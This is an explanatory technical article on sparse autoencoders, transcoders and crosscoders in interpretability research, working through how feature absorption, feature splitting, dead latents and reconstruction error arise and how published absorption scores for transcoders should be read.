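# Feature absorption, feature splitting, dead latents and dark matter in transcoders and crosscoders

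## How the methods work and what can go wrong with them

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. They are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) came first, and researchers have documented several faults in it. Transcoders and crosscoders also use a large dictionary of units, only a few of which are active at once, but they take their input from different places in the model or reconstruct something else. Whether they share the SAE's faults has to be tested, and much of the answer depends on the details of how each method works.

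### Inside a language model

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it and leaves the rest in place, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two components in each layer do the adding. Attention moves information between tokens, while the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block, works on one token at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard MLP block as

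$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $x$ is the vector that the block reads from the residual stream and $y$ is the vector that it adds back. The matrix $W_1$ maps $x$ into a much wider space, and each coordinate of that space is a neuron. The function $\sigma$ then acts on every neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Finally $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

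Individual neurons are often hard to interpret, even though $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, because many respond strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common. These neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, where a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input.

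Superposition causes less error when features are rare. Shi and colleagues give an example in which one dimension carries two features. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Polysemantic neurons also arise without superposition, when feature directions are orthogonal but do not line up with the neuron axes.

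If features are directions and only a few are active on any token, then an activation vector $a$ should be close to $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ is a list of their strengths, nearly all of them zero. The matrix $D$ is a sparse dictionary with many more columns than $a$ has dimensions. It is meant to replace polysemantic neurons with units that each stand for one thing, only a few of which are active on each token. Classical methods search for a new $z$ for every $a$, which is too slow at the scale of a language model. The SAE and its successors train an encoder that computes $z$ in one step.

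Each learned unit of such a dictionary is called a latent. It is better to keep the word "feature" for the concept that a latent may or may not represent, because the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active latents, whether or not they are meaningful. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and yield no insight into the model.

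### Five architectures in one notation

For a single token, let $x_\ell$ be the input to the MLP block of layer $\ell$, $y_\ell$ its output, and $a$ any activation vector from the residual stream or an MLP output. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the encoder and decoder matrices, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets, and $\phi$ is an activation function that leaves most latents at zero. Row $i$ of the encoder determines when latent $i$ fires, and column $i$ of the decoder is the direction it writes.

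**The SAE** reads an activation and reconstructs the same activation:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Researchers use sparse autoencoders for open-ended discovery of the features present at one point in a model. They can be applied as easily to the residual stream as to an MLP output. For an MLP block, they describe the output vector but not how the block computed it from its input.

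**The transcoder** fills the gap by reading the block's input and predicting the block's output:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

This has the same form as the MLP block, so a transcoder is in effect a wider and sparser substitute for it. Its main use is tracing circuits, the chains of influence that lead from input to answer. If we treat the model's normalisation steps as a fixed rescaling, a latent $j$ in an early layer directly contributes $z_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$ to the input of a latent $i$ in a later layer, where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of $j$ and $e_i$ is the encoder direction of $i$. Only $z_j$ changes with the prompt. The dot product depends only on the weights, so we can compute it once and reuse it for every prompt.

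**The skip transcoder** adds a learned linear map from input to output:

$$\hat y_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) proposed the skip transcoder because an ordinary transcoder's rank can be too low to match the MLP it approximates. Within any small region of its input space, a ReLU MLP behaves like a linear map of fairly high rank, meaning that its output can vary in many independent directions. A transcoder with 32 active latents behaves like a linear map of rank at most 32, as long as the same 32 stay active. The skip term can approximate the linear part of the MLP's computation, leaving the latents to approximate the rest. Skip transcoders have the same uses as ordinary transcoders but are meant to have lower reconstruction error.

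**The cross-layer transcoder (CLT)** has a separate set of latents for each layer. A latent reads at its own layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so the prediction for layer $m$ is a sum over all the layers up to it:

$$z_\ell = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y_m = \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to m}\,z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{m}.$$

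A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs only one latent for a feature that matters at ten layers, where separate transcoders might need ten. Researchers use CLTs to build attribution graphs, which map how active latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They replace all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions, hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run, and add error nodes for whatever the CLT missed. CLTs take a lot of compute because a model with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders. Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, needs 351 decoders.

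**The crosscoder** has one shared set of latents that reads activations from several layers together and reconstructs each of them with its own decoder:

$$z = \phi\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,a_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the crosscoder. It motivates the method with a hypothetical circuit in which two features combine into a third and all three then stay in the residual stream. Per-layer SAEs would produce 13 latents for this circuit, mostly duplicates, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three. The lengths of a latent's decoder vectors (its decoder norms) indicate at which layers the latent matters, and its direction can change from layer to layer.

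The index $\ell$ can run over models instead of layers. A crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat version learns some latents that both models share and others that appear, from their decoder norms, to belong to only one. Researchers call this use model diffing.

Lindsey and colleagues treat the SAE and the transcoder as special cases of the crosscoder, and they classify crosscoders by what each latent can read. In the acausal form given above, each latent reads every layer, so the reconstruction of a layer can depend on later layers. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. The CLT is strictly causal because its latents read the input to a computation and predict only its output.

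### Sparsity rules

All five architectures are trained to minimise the squared distance between target and reconstruction while keeping L0, the average number of active latents per token, low. Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, because a small change in an activation almost never changes the count. Researchers have found several ways round this, and the one they choose affects the faults that result.

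The L1 penalty adds a term $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ to the loss, which pushes all activations down and many of them to zero. Training could reduce this term just by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. To prevent this, researchers either fix the decoder vectors at length one or multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means that a latent activates too weakly even when its feature is clearly present.

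*TopK.* The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so there is no $\lambda$ to tune and no shrinkage of the values it keeps. $k$ is the same for every token, however simple or complicated the token is.

*BatchTopK* keeps the $Bk$ largest latent activations in a batch of $B$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this rule, so that a token's latents do not depend on which other tokens are in its batch.

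With JumpReLU, each latent has a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Training penalizes the number of active latents to keep the code sparse. The jump at the threshold has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximation called a straight-through estimator.

Sparsity penalties are more complicated in dictionaries that write to several places. Lindsey and colleagues penalise each crosscoder latent by its activation times the sum of its decoder norms, $\lambda \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$. They report that using the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors instead gives a better trade-off between error and L0 across the whole model, but they preferred the sum for finding latents specific to one layer or one model. The CLT loss in Barez and colleagues combines JumpReLU with a penalty that rises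 steeply for small activations and levels off for large ones, so the penalty approximates a count of active latents.

### The faults and how researchers measure them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found the standard example of feature absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One latent in layer 3 appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The specific latent's decoder direction is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's, but the specific latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Nobody would notice the general latent's exception by looking at the examples on which it fires. Absorption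 happens because training for sparsity favors activating one latent over two.

Measuring absorption requires knowing where the general latent should have fired. Chanin and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect each first letter, and they find the latents that best detect the same letter. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. For each such token, they estimate how much setting each latent to zero would hurt the model's spelling answer. A token counts as absorbed when one latent has by far the largest effect and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

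The rate is conservative, as its designers acknowledge. It misses cases where the main latent fires weakly rather than not at all, and cases where several latents share the absorbed part. It also fails beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the letter information to another token.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a fraction. Let $p$ be the probe direction, $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$ (both of length one), $M$ the set of main latents and $A$ the set of absorbing ones. On a token where the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the model's own activation contains, the score is

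$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in A} z_i\, d_i \cdot p \;+\; \sum_{i \in M} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}.$$

If the main latents contribute 2 units and other latents 6, the token scores 0.75. Tokens that do not meet the condition score zero, and the final score is the average over all tokens that the probe gets right. With the benchmark's default settings, any latent with a positive component along $p$ can count as absorbing. The score therefore counts more cases as absorption than the absorption rate does, and a value on one scale is little guide to the value on the other. *SAEBench* also reports one minus the score, so that higher is better in its charts.

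Both groups designed their measures for SAEs on the residual stream, where the dictionary reconstructs the same vector that the probe takes as input. A transcoder takes one vector as input and reconstructs another, so anyone who scores it has to choose which of the two to probe.

*Feature splitting* originally meant that one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several in a larger dictionary trained on the same activations. For example, a "math" latent may be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry" latents. Splitting is not always harmful. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with separate latents for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", and they note that either one combined latent or two separate ones could be more useful, depending on the purpose. They detect splitting with a probe limited to $k$ latents. If allowing one more latent raises the probe's F1 score (a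 combined measure of precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as part of a split. This test needs a concept with known labels, and it checks whether that concept is spread over several latents within one dictionary. Observing splitting in the original sense requires at least two dictionaries of different widths.

A latent is *dead* if it outputs zero on every token in a large sample, such as ten million tokens. Dead latents still take up memory and computation, and a dictionary of 16,000 latents with half of them dead has only 8,000 that work. Researchers usually measure the share of latents that have not fired over a stated number of tokens. Smaller samples give higher shares, because a latent for a rare name may need millions of tokens before it fires. Some researchers use a minimum firing rate instead, and Barez and colleagues mention 0.01 per cent as one possible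 cut-off. They put the share of dead latents in poorly tuned SAEs at 10 to 50 per cent, and attribute the problem to bad starting weights, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from latents that have already captured the common patterns. Several training techniques revive dead latents or prevent them.

*Dark matter.* If an MLP block writes the vector $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary returns $(3, 3)$, the difference $(0, 1)$ is the residual error on that token. Researchers call such error dark matter because it may contain features that no latent captures. The standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

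$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - \hat t\,\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert t - \bar t\,\rVert^2},$$

where $t$ is the target, $\hat t$ its reconstruction and $\bar t$ the average target. An FVU of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variance is missing.

A small reconstruction error can still worsen the model's predictions if it falls on a direction that the model relies on, so researchers also put the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *SAEBench* expresses this as loss recovered. If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the activation set to zero and 3.5 with the reconstruction, then the reconstruction recovers 4.5 of the 5.0-point increase, or 90 per cent.

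FVU figures are comparable only when the target is the same. An SAE trained on MLP outputs and a transcoder for the same block share a target, but the SAE receives that target as its input, while the transcoder has to compute it from the MLP's input. A skip transcoder's FVU can also fall without its latents explaining any more variance, because $W_{\text{skip}}$, a dense matrix that nobody has broken into interpretable parts, explains some of it.

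### Separating the objective from the training

For each fault, we need to know whether it also occurs in transcoders and crosscoders. If either has less of it than SAEs do, we also need to know whether the improvement came from the new objective or from a training fix that could also have been applied to an SAE.

The second question is easy to get wrong because remedies can have large effects even when the objective stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on identical data in identical order. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of growing size that must each reconstruct the target alone, had the best absorption scores. They still reconstruct the same activation they read. A Matryoshka transcoder might well look better than an ordinary SAE, but that comparison could not show whether the nested dictionaries or the transcoder objective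 caused the improvement. Separating the two effects would also require testing an ordinary transcoder and a Matryoshka SAE.

Paulo and colleagues argue that a transcoder only changes the SAE's objective, that this cannot fix inefficiencies in training, and that methods such as Matryoshka may help both SAEs and transcoders. Their experiments suit a comparison of the two, since they trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on the same MLP blocks, all with TopK and no auxiliary loss terms.

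Smaller details can also make comparisons less reliable. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, so two dictionaries need the same width and a similar L0 for their scores to be comparable. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing each method at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. An SAE's decoder can start as the transpose of its encoder, which the *SAEBench* team found important for avoiding dead latents, whereas Paulo and colleagues start the decoders of their skip transcoders at zero. A difference in dead latents between two such dictionaries could come from the starting weights alone.

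The experiments mostly use open models of up to 27 billion parameters, and many use far smaller ones. Paulo and colleagues worked with Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and Chanin and colleagues with Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Lindsey and colleagues trained their first cross-layer crosscoders on an unnamed 18-layer model. Computing time is one reason for the modest sizes. Barez and colleagues estimate that a full set of CLTs for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. They add that most of the evidence on SAE variants comes from the Llama and Gemma families, and that nobody has established how far it holds for others.

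## Absorption scores of transcoders and skip transcoders

A short calculation shows why training for sparsity causes absorption in an SAE, and it applies to transcoders with very few changes. However, Paulo and colleagues got mixed results when they scored SAEs and skip transcoders on three language models. Their metric assumes that a dictionary reconstructs its own input.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

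Let $w_1$ be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and $w_2$ the direction of a specific one, such as "is the word *short*". They are orthogonal unit vectors. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so an activation is $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability that the activation is $w_1$, and $p_{11}$ the probability that it is $w_1 + w_2$.

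A dictionary with decoder directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ matches the features exactly. Both latents fire on $w_1 + w_2$, so the expected L0 is $p_{10} + 2p_{11}$. Replacing the direction $w_2$ with $w_1 + w_2$ keeps the reconstruction of every activation perfect, but the specific latent can now reconstruct $w_1 + w_2$ without the general latent firing, which lowers the expected L0 to $p_{10} + p_{11}$.

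Suppose the general feature occurs alone on 9 per cent of tokens and together with the specific feature on 1 per cent, so $p_{10} = 0.09$ and $p_{11} = 0.01$. Absorption then lowers L0 from 0.11 to 0.10 without reducing accuracy, but the general latent no longer fires on one in ten of the tokens where its feature is present.

Chanin and colleagues show how an L1 penalty can lead to absorption gradually. They consider two ReLU latents without offsets, where $u_i$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction:

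$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad u_2 = w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1.$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On the input $w_1 + w_2$, the general latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent with strength 1. Their outputs sum to $(1-\delta)w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1$, which equals $w_1 + w_2$ for every $\delta$. The expected L1 penalty is $p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$, so any increase in $\delta$ reduces it. L0 stays at 0.11 until $\delta$ reaches 1 and the general latent stops firing on this input.

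Shi and colleagues note that this proof covers only one family of dictionaries, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs. They also note that the decoder directions have no fixed length, and the absorbing direction $d_2$ grows from length 1 to length $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. If the penalty weights each activation by decoder length, its value on a token containing both features is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41. In the example above, the total penalty then falls from 0.11 to about 0.104 instead of 0.10. The incentive to absorb is weaker but remains at every value of $\delta$.

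Absorption also helps TopK dictionaries, even though they have no sparsity penalty to reduce. If only one latent may fire, the dictionary $(w_1, w_2)$ can reconstruct only half of $w_1 + w_2$, while the absorbing dictionary reconstructs all of it. With a larger $k$, absorption allows another latent to fire. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ on artificial data with 12 orthogonal features, one of which occurred only alongside another, and found clear absorption between the two.

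The main toy experiment used four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. One specific feature was then made to occur only alongside a more general one, with its overall frequency kept at 5 per cent. The general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific latent's decoder became a mixture of the two directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly. Because the features were orthogonal, the result shows that absorption does not depend on superposition.

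Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the general feature vary in strength, its latent fired at 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1.0, and not at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. The absorbing latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the general latent fires weakly to make up any shortfall in the general direction. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent fired at only 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 when the general feature occurred alone.

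### The same saving when the dictionary predicts an MLP

Suppose an MLP block receives $0$, $w_1$ or $w_1 + w_2$, and we subtract a constant offset from its outputs so that it returns $0$ for the input $0$. Let $v_1$ be its output for $w_1$, and let $v_2$ be its output for $w_1 + w_2$ minus $v_1$. Its output for $w_1 + w_2$ is then $v_1 + v_2$, whatever the block computes. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ need not be orthogonal to each other or related to $w_1$ and $w_2$.

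| Transcoder | Encoder directions | Decoder directions | Active latents on $w_1$ | Active latents on $w_1 + w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $w_1,\; w_2$ | $v_1,\; v_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | $w_1 - w_2,\; w_2$ | $v_1,\; v_1 + v_2$ | 1 | 1 |

Both transcoders predict the block's output exactly, and their expected L0 values are again 0.11 and 0.10. The difference remains because L0 depends on how many latents fire, which the encoder determines from the input. The decoder only has to write $v_1 + v_2$ with one latent, and the transcoder objective does not prevent this.

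Weighting the penalty by decoder length does not remove the incentive. As $\delta$ rises, the specific latent's decoder becomes $v_2 + \delta v_1$, whose length is at most $\lVert v_2 \rVert + \delta \lVert v_1 \rVert$, while the general latent's contribution to the penalty falls by $\delta \lVert v_1 \rVert$. So the total penalty never rises, and it falls unless $v_1$ and $v_2$ point in the same direction or one of them is zero.

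When $v_2 = 0$, transcoders do have an advantage over some SAEs. If a block treats "short" like any other word beginning with S, a transcoder doesn't need a "short" latent, and the general latent can fire on every S word. An SAE trained on the block's input still has to reconstruct $w_2$, so it still gains from absorption. An SAE trained on the block's output doesn't have to reconstruct $w_2$, so it has the same advantage as the transcoder. Paulo and colleagues trained their SAEs on MLP outputs, so their transcoders could not have had this advantage over the SAEs.

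### When a silent latent is correct

One objection to counting absorption in transcoders is that a transcoder latent is supposed to describe something the block does, and the block may not act on every concept present in its input. If the block does not respond to "starts with S" on the word "short", then a latent that represents the block's usual response to S words should be inactive there.

For example, suppose the block writes $(1, 0)$ for most S words. If it writes $(1, 1)$ for "short", its usual response is still present, and an absorbing transcoder uses the "short" latent to write that response instead of the general latent. If the block writes $(0, 1)$ for "short", the "short" latent writes $(0, 1)$ and has absorbed nothing. If the general latent also fired in this case, it would add an unwanted $(1, 0)$ that another latent would have to cancel. The same latents fire in both cases,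 so the firing pattern alone can't distinguish absorption from an accurate description of the block.

This could easily happen with spelling. The residual stream carries information past each MLP block unchanged, so once an early layer has written a word's first letter there, later blocks don't need to write it again. A probe on the residual stream would still detect the letter on "short" at a layer whose MLP block did nothing with it.

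To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to check whether the block's output on "short" contains its usual response to S words, and which latent supplies it. Chanin and colleagues ran a similar check for their SAE example, measuring the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The large effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test. An equivalent test on a transcoder would remove the block's usual response, $v_1$, from the specific latent's decoder.

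So the objection justifies an inactive general latent only where the block omits its usual response. If the block still writes that response, absorption can arise in the transcoder for the same reason as in an SAE.

### Skip connections and tied weights

A skip transcoder can avoid the problem completely in the example above, because a linear map that sends $w_1$ to $v_1$ and $w_2$ to $v_2$ predicts all three outputs without any active latents. The skip connection therefore removes the incentive to absorb for the part of the computation it handles, but only by moving that part into the uninterpreted skip matrix.

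In a real model, the skip connection leaves a remainder for the latents to predict, because the MLP is nonlinear and the skip connection applies the same matrix to every token. If this remainder is $r_1$ on the input $w_1$ and $r_1 + r_2$ on $w_1 + w_2$, the earlier calculation applies with $r_1$ and $r_2$ in place of $v_1$ and $v_2$. A skip connection may therefore reduce absorption for some features and leave it unchanged for others. How much it helps depends on how the block treats each pair of features, which we cannot determine from this calculation.

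Another possible cure is to tie the weights, using the same direction for a latent's encoder and decoder. Absorption requires the general latent to have encoder direction $w_1 - w_2$ but decoder direction $w_1$. A latent tied to $w_1$ has a dot product of 1 with both $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$, so no threshold can make it fire on only one of them. In toy experiments, SAEs with tied weights recovered the true features without absorption, even with ten features in nine dimensions, although their reconstruction was then imperfect.

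This argument relies on each latent having its own threshold. Under TopK, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' values, so even a tied SAE can still absorb. Suppose two latents are tied to $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and only one can fire. On $w_1$, their values are 1 and about 0.71, so the general latent fires. On $w_1 + w_2$, their values are 1 and about 1.41, so the specific latent fires instead. The reconstruction is perfect both times.

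Tying a transcoder's weights would defeat most of its purpose. The input and output vectors have the same number of coordinates, so the encoder and decoder directions can be made equal, but then every latent has to write the direction it reads. In the example, this would require $v_1 = w_1$. More generally, while the same latents stay active, a tied ReLU transcoder applies a symmetric matrix to its input and adds a constant, and there is no reason to expect an MLP block to behave that way.

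Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions might help to detect absorption in SAEs. In a transcoder, the two directions normally differ anyway because they lie in different spaces, so a mismatch is not a sign of absorption.

### Absorption rates in sparse autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues provide the SAE baseline. They prompt the model with several words and their first letters, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then have it give the first letter of a new word. They train probes on the residual stream at the new word's token, using 80 per cent of the words for training and the rest for testing. Spelling suits this experiment because the correct answer is known for every word, and the model's answer shows whether it uses the first-letter information.

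None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they scored, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, had first-letter latents that matched the linear probes. The "starts with S" latent that misses "short", for example, reaches an F1 score of 0.81. First-letter latents tended to be precise but miss many words in SAEs with a low L0, while those in SAEs with a high L0 caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

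A token counts towards the absorption rate only if zeroing the absorbing latent lowers the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by at least 1.0 more than zeroing any other latent does. Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates in the sweep at about 0.35, and note that nobody has estimated how often the metric gives false positives.

The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity but showed no obvious pattern across layers. It varied greatly between letters, so an average over all 26 can hide large differences. The team also found absorption in SAEs it trained on other models, including TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B.

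### The test on Pythia, Llama and Gemma

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders on Pythia 160M, but only SAEs and skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each dictionary on 8 billion tokens, from the Pile for Pythia and from RedPajama v2 for the other two models. The main comparison uses dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Pythia and 131,072 for Llama and Gemma, with 32 latents active on each token. These dictionaries are very sparse, and the Llama and Gemma ones are twice as wide as the widest SAEs Chanin and colleagues tested, so substantial absorption would not be surprising in either architecture.

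The paper then uses *SAEBench* to measure how often specific latents absorb first-letter features. A lower score means less absorption. Skip transcoders scored lower than SAEs on 3 of the 4 Gemma layers tested, but higher on 6 of 8 Llama layers and 4 of 6 Pythia layers.

These counts are weak evidence in either direction. If each layer were a fair coin toss, a given architecture would win at least 3 of 4 layers on Gemma 31 per cent of the time, at least 6 of 8 on Llama 14 per cent of the time, and at least 4 of 6 on Pythia 34 per cent of the time. Llama and Pythia together have 10 of 14 layers against the skip transcoders, and a count at least that high would still arise about 9 per cent of the time. Neighbouring layers in one model are also unlikely to be independent, which weakens the evidence further.

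The paper is inconsistent about absorption. Its introduction lists absorption among the areas where transcoders show improved quality. The results section says that SAEs and transcoders behave similarly and that the scores are noisy, and the future work discussion says that transcoders and skip transcoders "can exhibit it just as much as SAEs". The layer counts support the two later statements.

Paulo and colleagues never define the ± in their absorption tables, so the error bars do not establish whether the two architectures differ. The ± may show the variation between letters, since *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists the standard deviation across letters among the outputs of the absorption metric. If so, the ± is much larger than the uncertainty of the mean. With 26 independent letters, a standard deviation of 0.10 would give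 the mean a standard error of only about 0.02. Overlapping bars would then not show that two dictionaries were equally good. A fairer test would compare the two architectures letter by letter, since the same letters may be difficult for both. Variation between letters would also not show how much a score changes when researchers retrain the dictionary from new random weights.

In the same paper, transcoders score clearly higher than SAEs on automated interpretability. A language model describes each latent from texts that activate it, and a judge uses the description to predict which other texts activate it. On this detection task, with 32 active latents, skip transcoders score 79.6 per cent on Gemma, compared with 75.8 for SAEs, and 79.4 on Llama, compared with 71.7. On Pythia 160M, SAEs score 70.2, ordinary transcoders 78.7 and skip transcoders 80.9.

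Latents can have higher interpretability scores and still show just as much absorption. The detection test for each latent uses 50 examples that activate it and 50 that do not. A "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on a few S words can still score well, because those words may be rare or absent among the 50 non-activating examples. The absorption metric tests specifically for these missing words. Paulo and colleagues also found no significant difference between SAEs and skip transcoders in how often their latents fire, and take this as a sign that the two work in similar ways.

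### How the metric applies to a transcoder

Only part of the absorption metric in *SAEBench* transfers easily to a transcoder. The step that finds the main latents for a letter does, because it uses only the latents' activations, which a transcoder also produces.

The absorption metric is hard to apply to what a transcoder's latents write. To compute it, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) projects each latent's contribution onto a probe direction in the residual stream. A transcoder's decoder writes MLP outputs, which can represent a letter with a different direction than the MLP's input does. The calculation still runs without an error because the vectors have the same dimension.

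Paulo and colleagues do not say which activation they used for the probe or whether they changed the metric for transcoders. The choice of activation can reverse the result. Take the absorbing transcoder from the table above, and suppose that $w_1$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. A probe trained on the MLP input learns the direction $w_1$. The specific latent writes $v_1 + v_2$, which has no component along $w_1$, so the metric detects no absorption. A probe trained on the MLP output learns $v_1$. The specific latent then supplies all of the output's component along the probe direction while the general latent is inactive, so the absorption score for that token is 1, the highest possible.

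Using the MLP output for both architectures would give the fairest comparison, since the SAEs and the transcoders in this experiment all reconstruct that output. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* already scores SAEs this way, with separate absorption scores for MLP outputs and the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. An MLP-output probe would also help with the objection about silent latents, because it tests whether the block's output contains the letter. If Paulo and colleagues instead used a residual-stream probe for both architectures, the two would at least be tested the same way, but neither score would have its original meaning. If they used a different probe for each, the scores could not be compared.

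The skip connection could also make skip transcoders look worse on this metric than they are, unless researchers account for the skip matrix separately. Suppose the activation contains 8 units of the probe direction. In an SAE, the main latents supply 7 and other latents supply 1, so the benchmark's formula gives an absorption score of $1/(1+7)$, or 0.125. In a skip transcoder, the skip matrix might supply 6 units, leaving 1 for the main latents and 1 for the others. The score would then be $1/(1+1)$, or 0.5, although the other latents contribute no more than in the SAE.

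A related problem kept Paulo and colleagues from adapting the benchmark's tests of unlearning and concept erasure, which require the latents to contain all the information in the residual stream at a given token. They suggest turning a skip transcoder into a residual-stream model by adding the identity matrix to its skip connection, so that the original input passes through along with the predicted MLP output. This would put the target in the space of a residual-stream probe, but the identity matrix would supply most of the letter information that earlier layers had written. The metric would still have to separate that information from what the latents add.

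### Evidence beyond the first-letter scores

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) avoids having to choose a probe by using an artificial model whose true features are known. It found that transcoders recovered the directions the model writes with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for SAE decoders. The transcoders' normalised reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.01 against 0.038. Transcoders also did better with 4 or 16 active latents, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions of both architectures, each trained from three random seeds.

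This is good evidence that transcoders can recover features better than SAEs in at least one controlled setting, but it does not measure absorption. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal and equally long, an absorbing latent that writes $v_1 + v_2$ still has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with $v_2$. The general latent's decoder still matches its feature perfectly, because absorption affects only which inputs that latent fires on. The average similarity for the pair would be about 0.85 despite complete absorption. To find absorption in such a model, researchers would also have to check whether each latent fires on every input that contains its feature.

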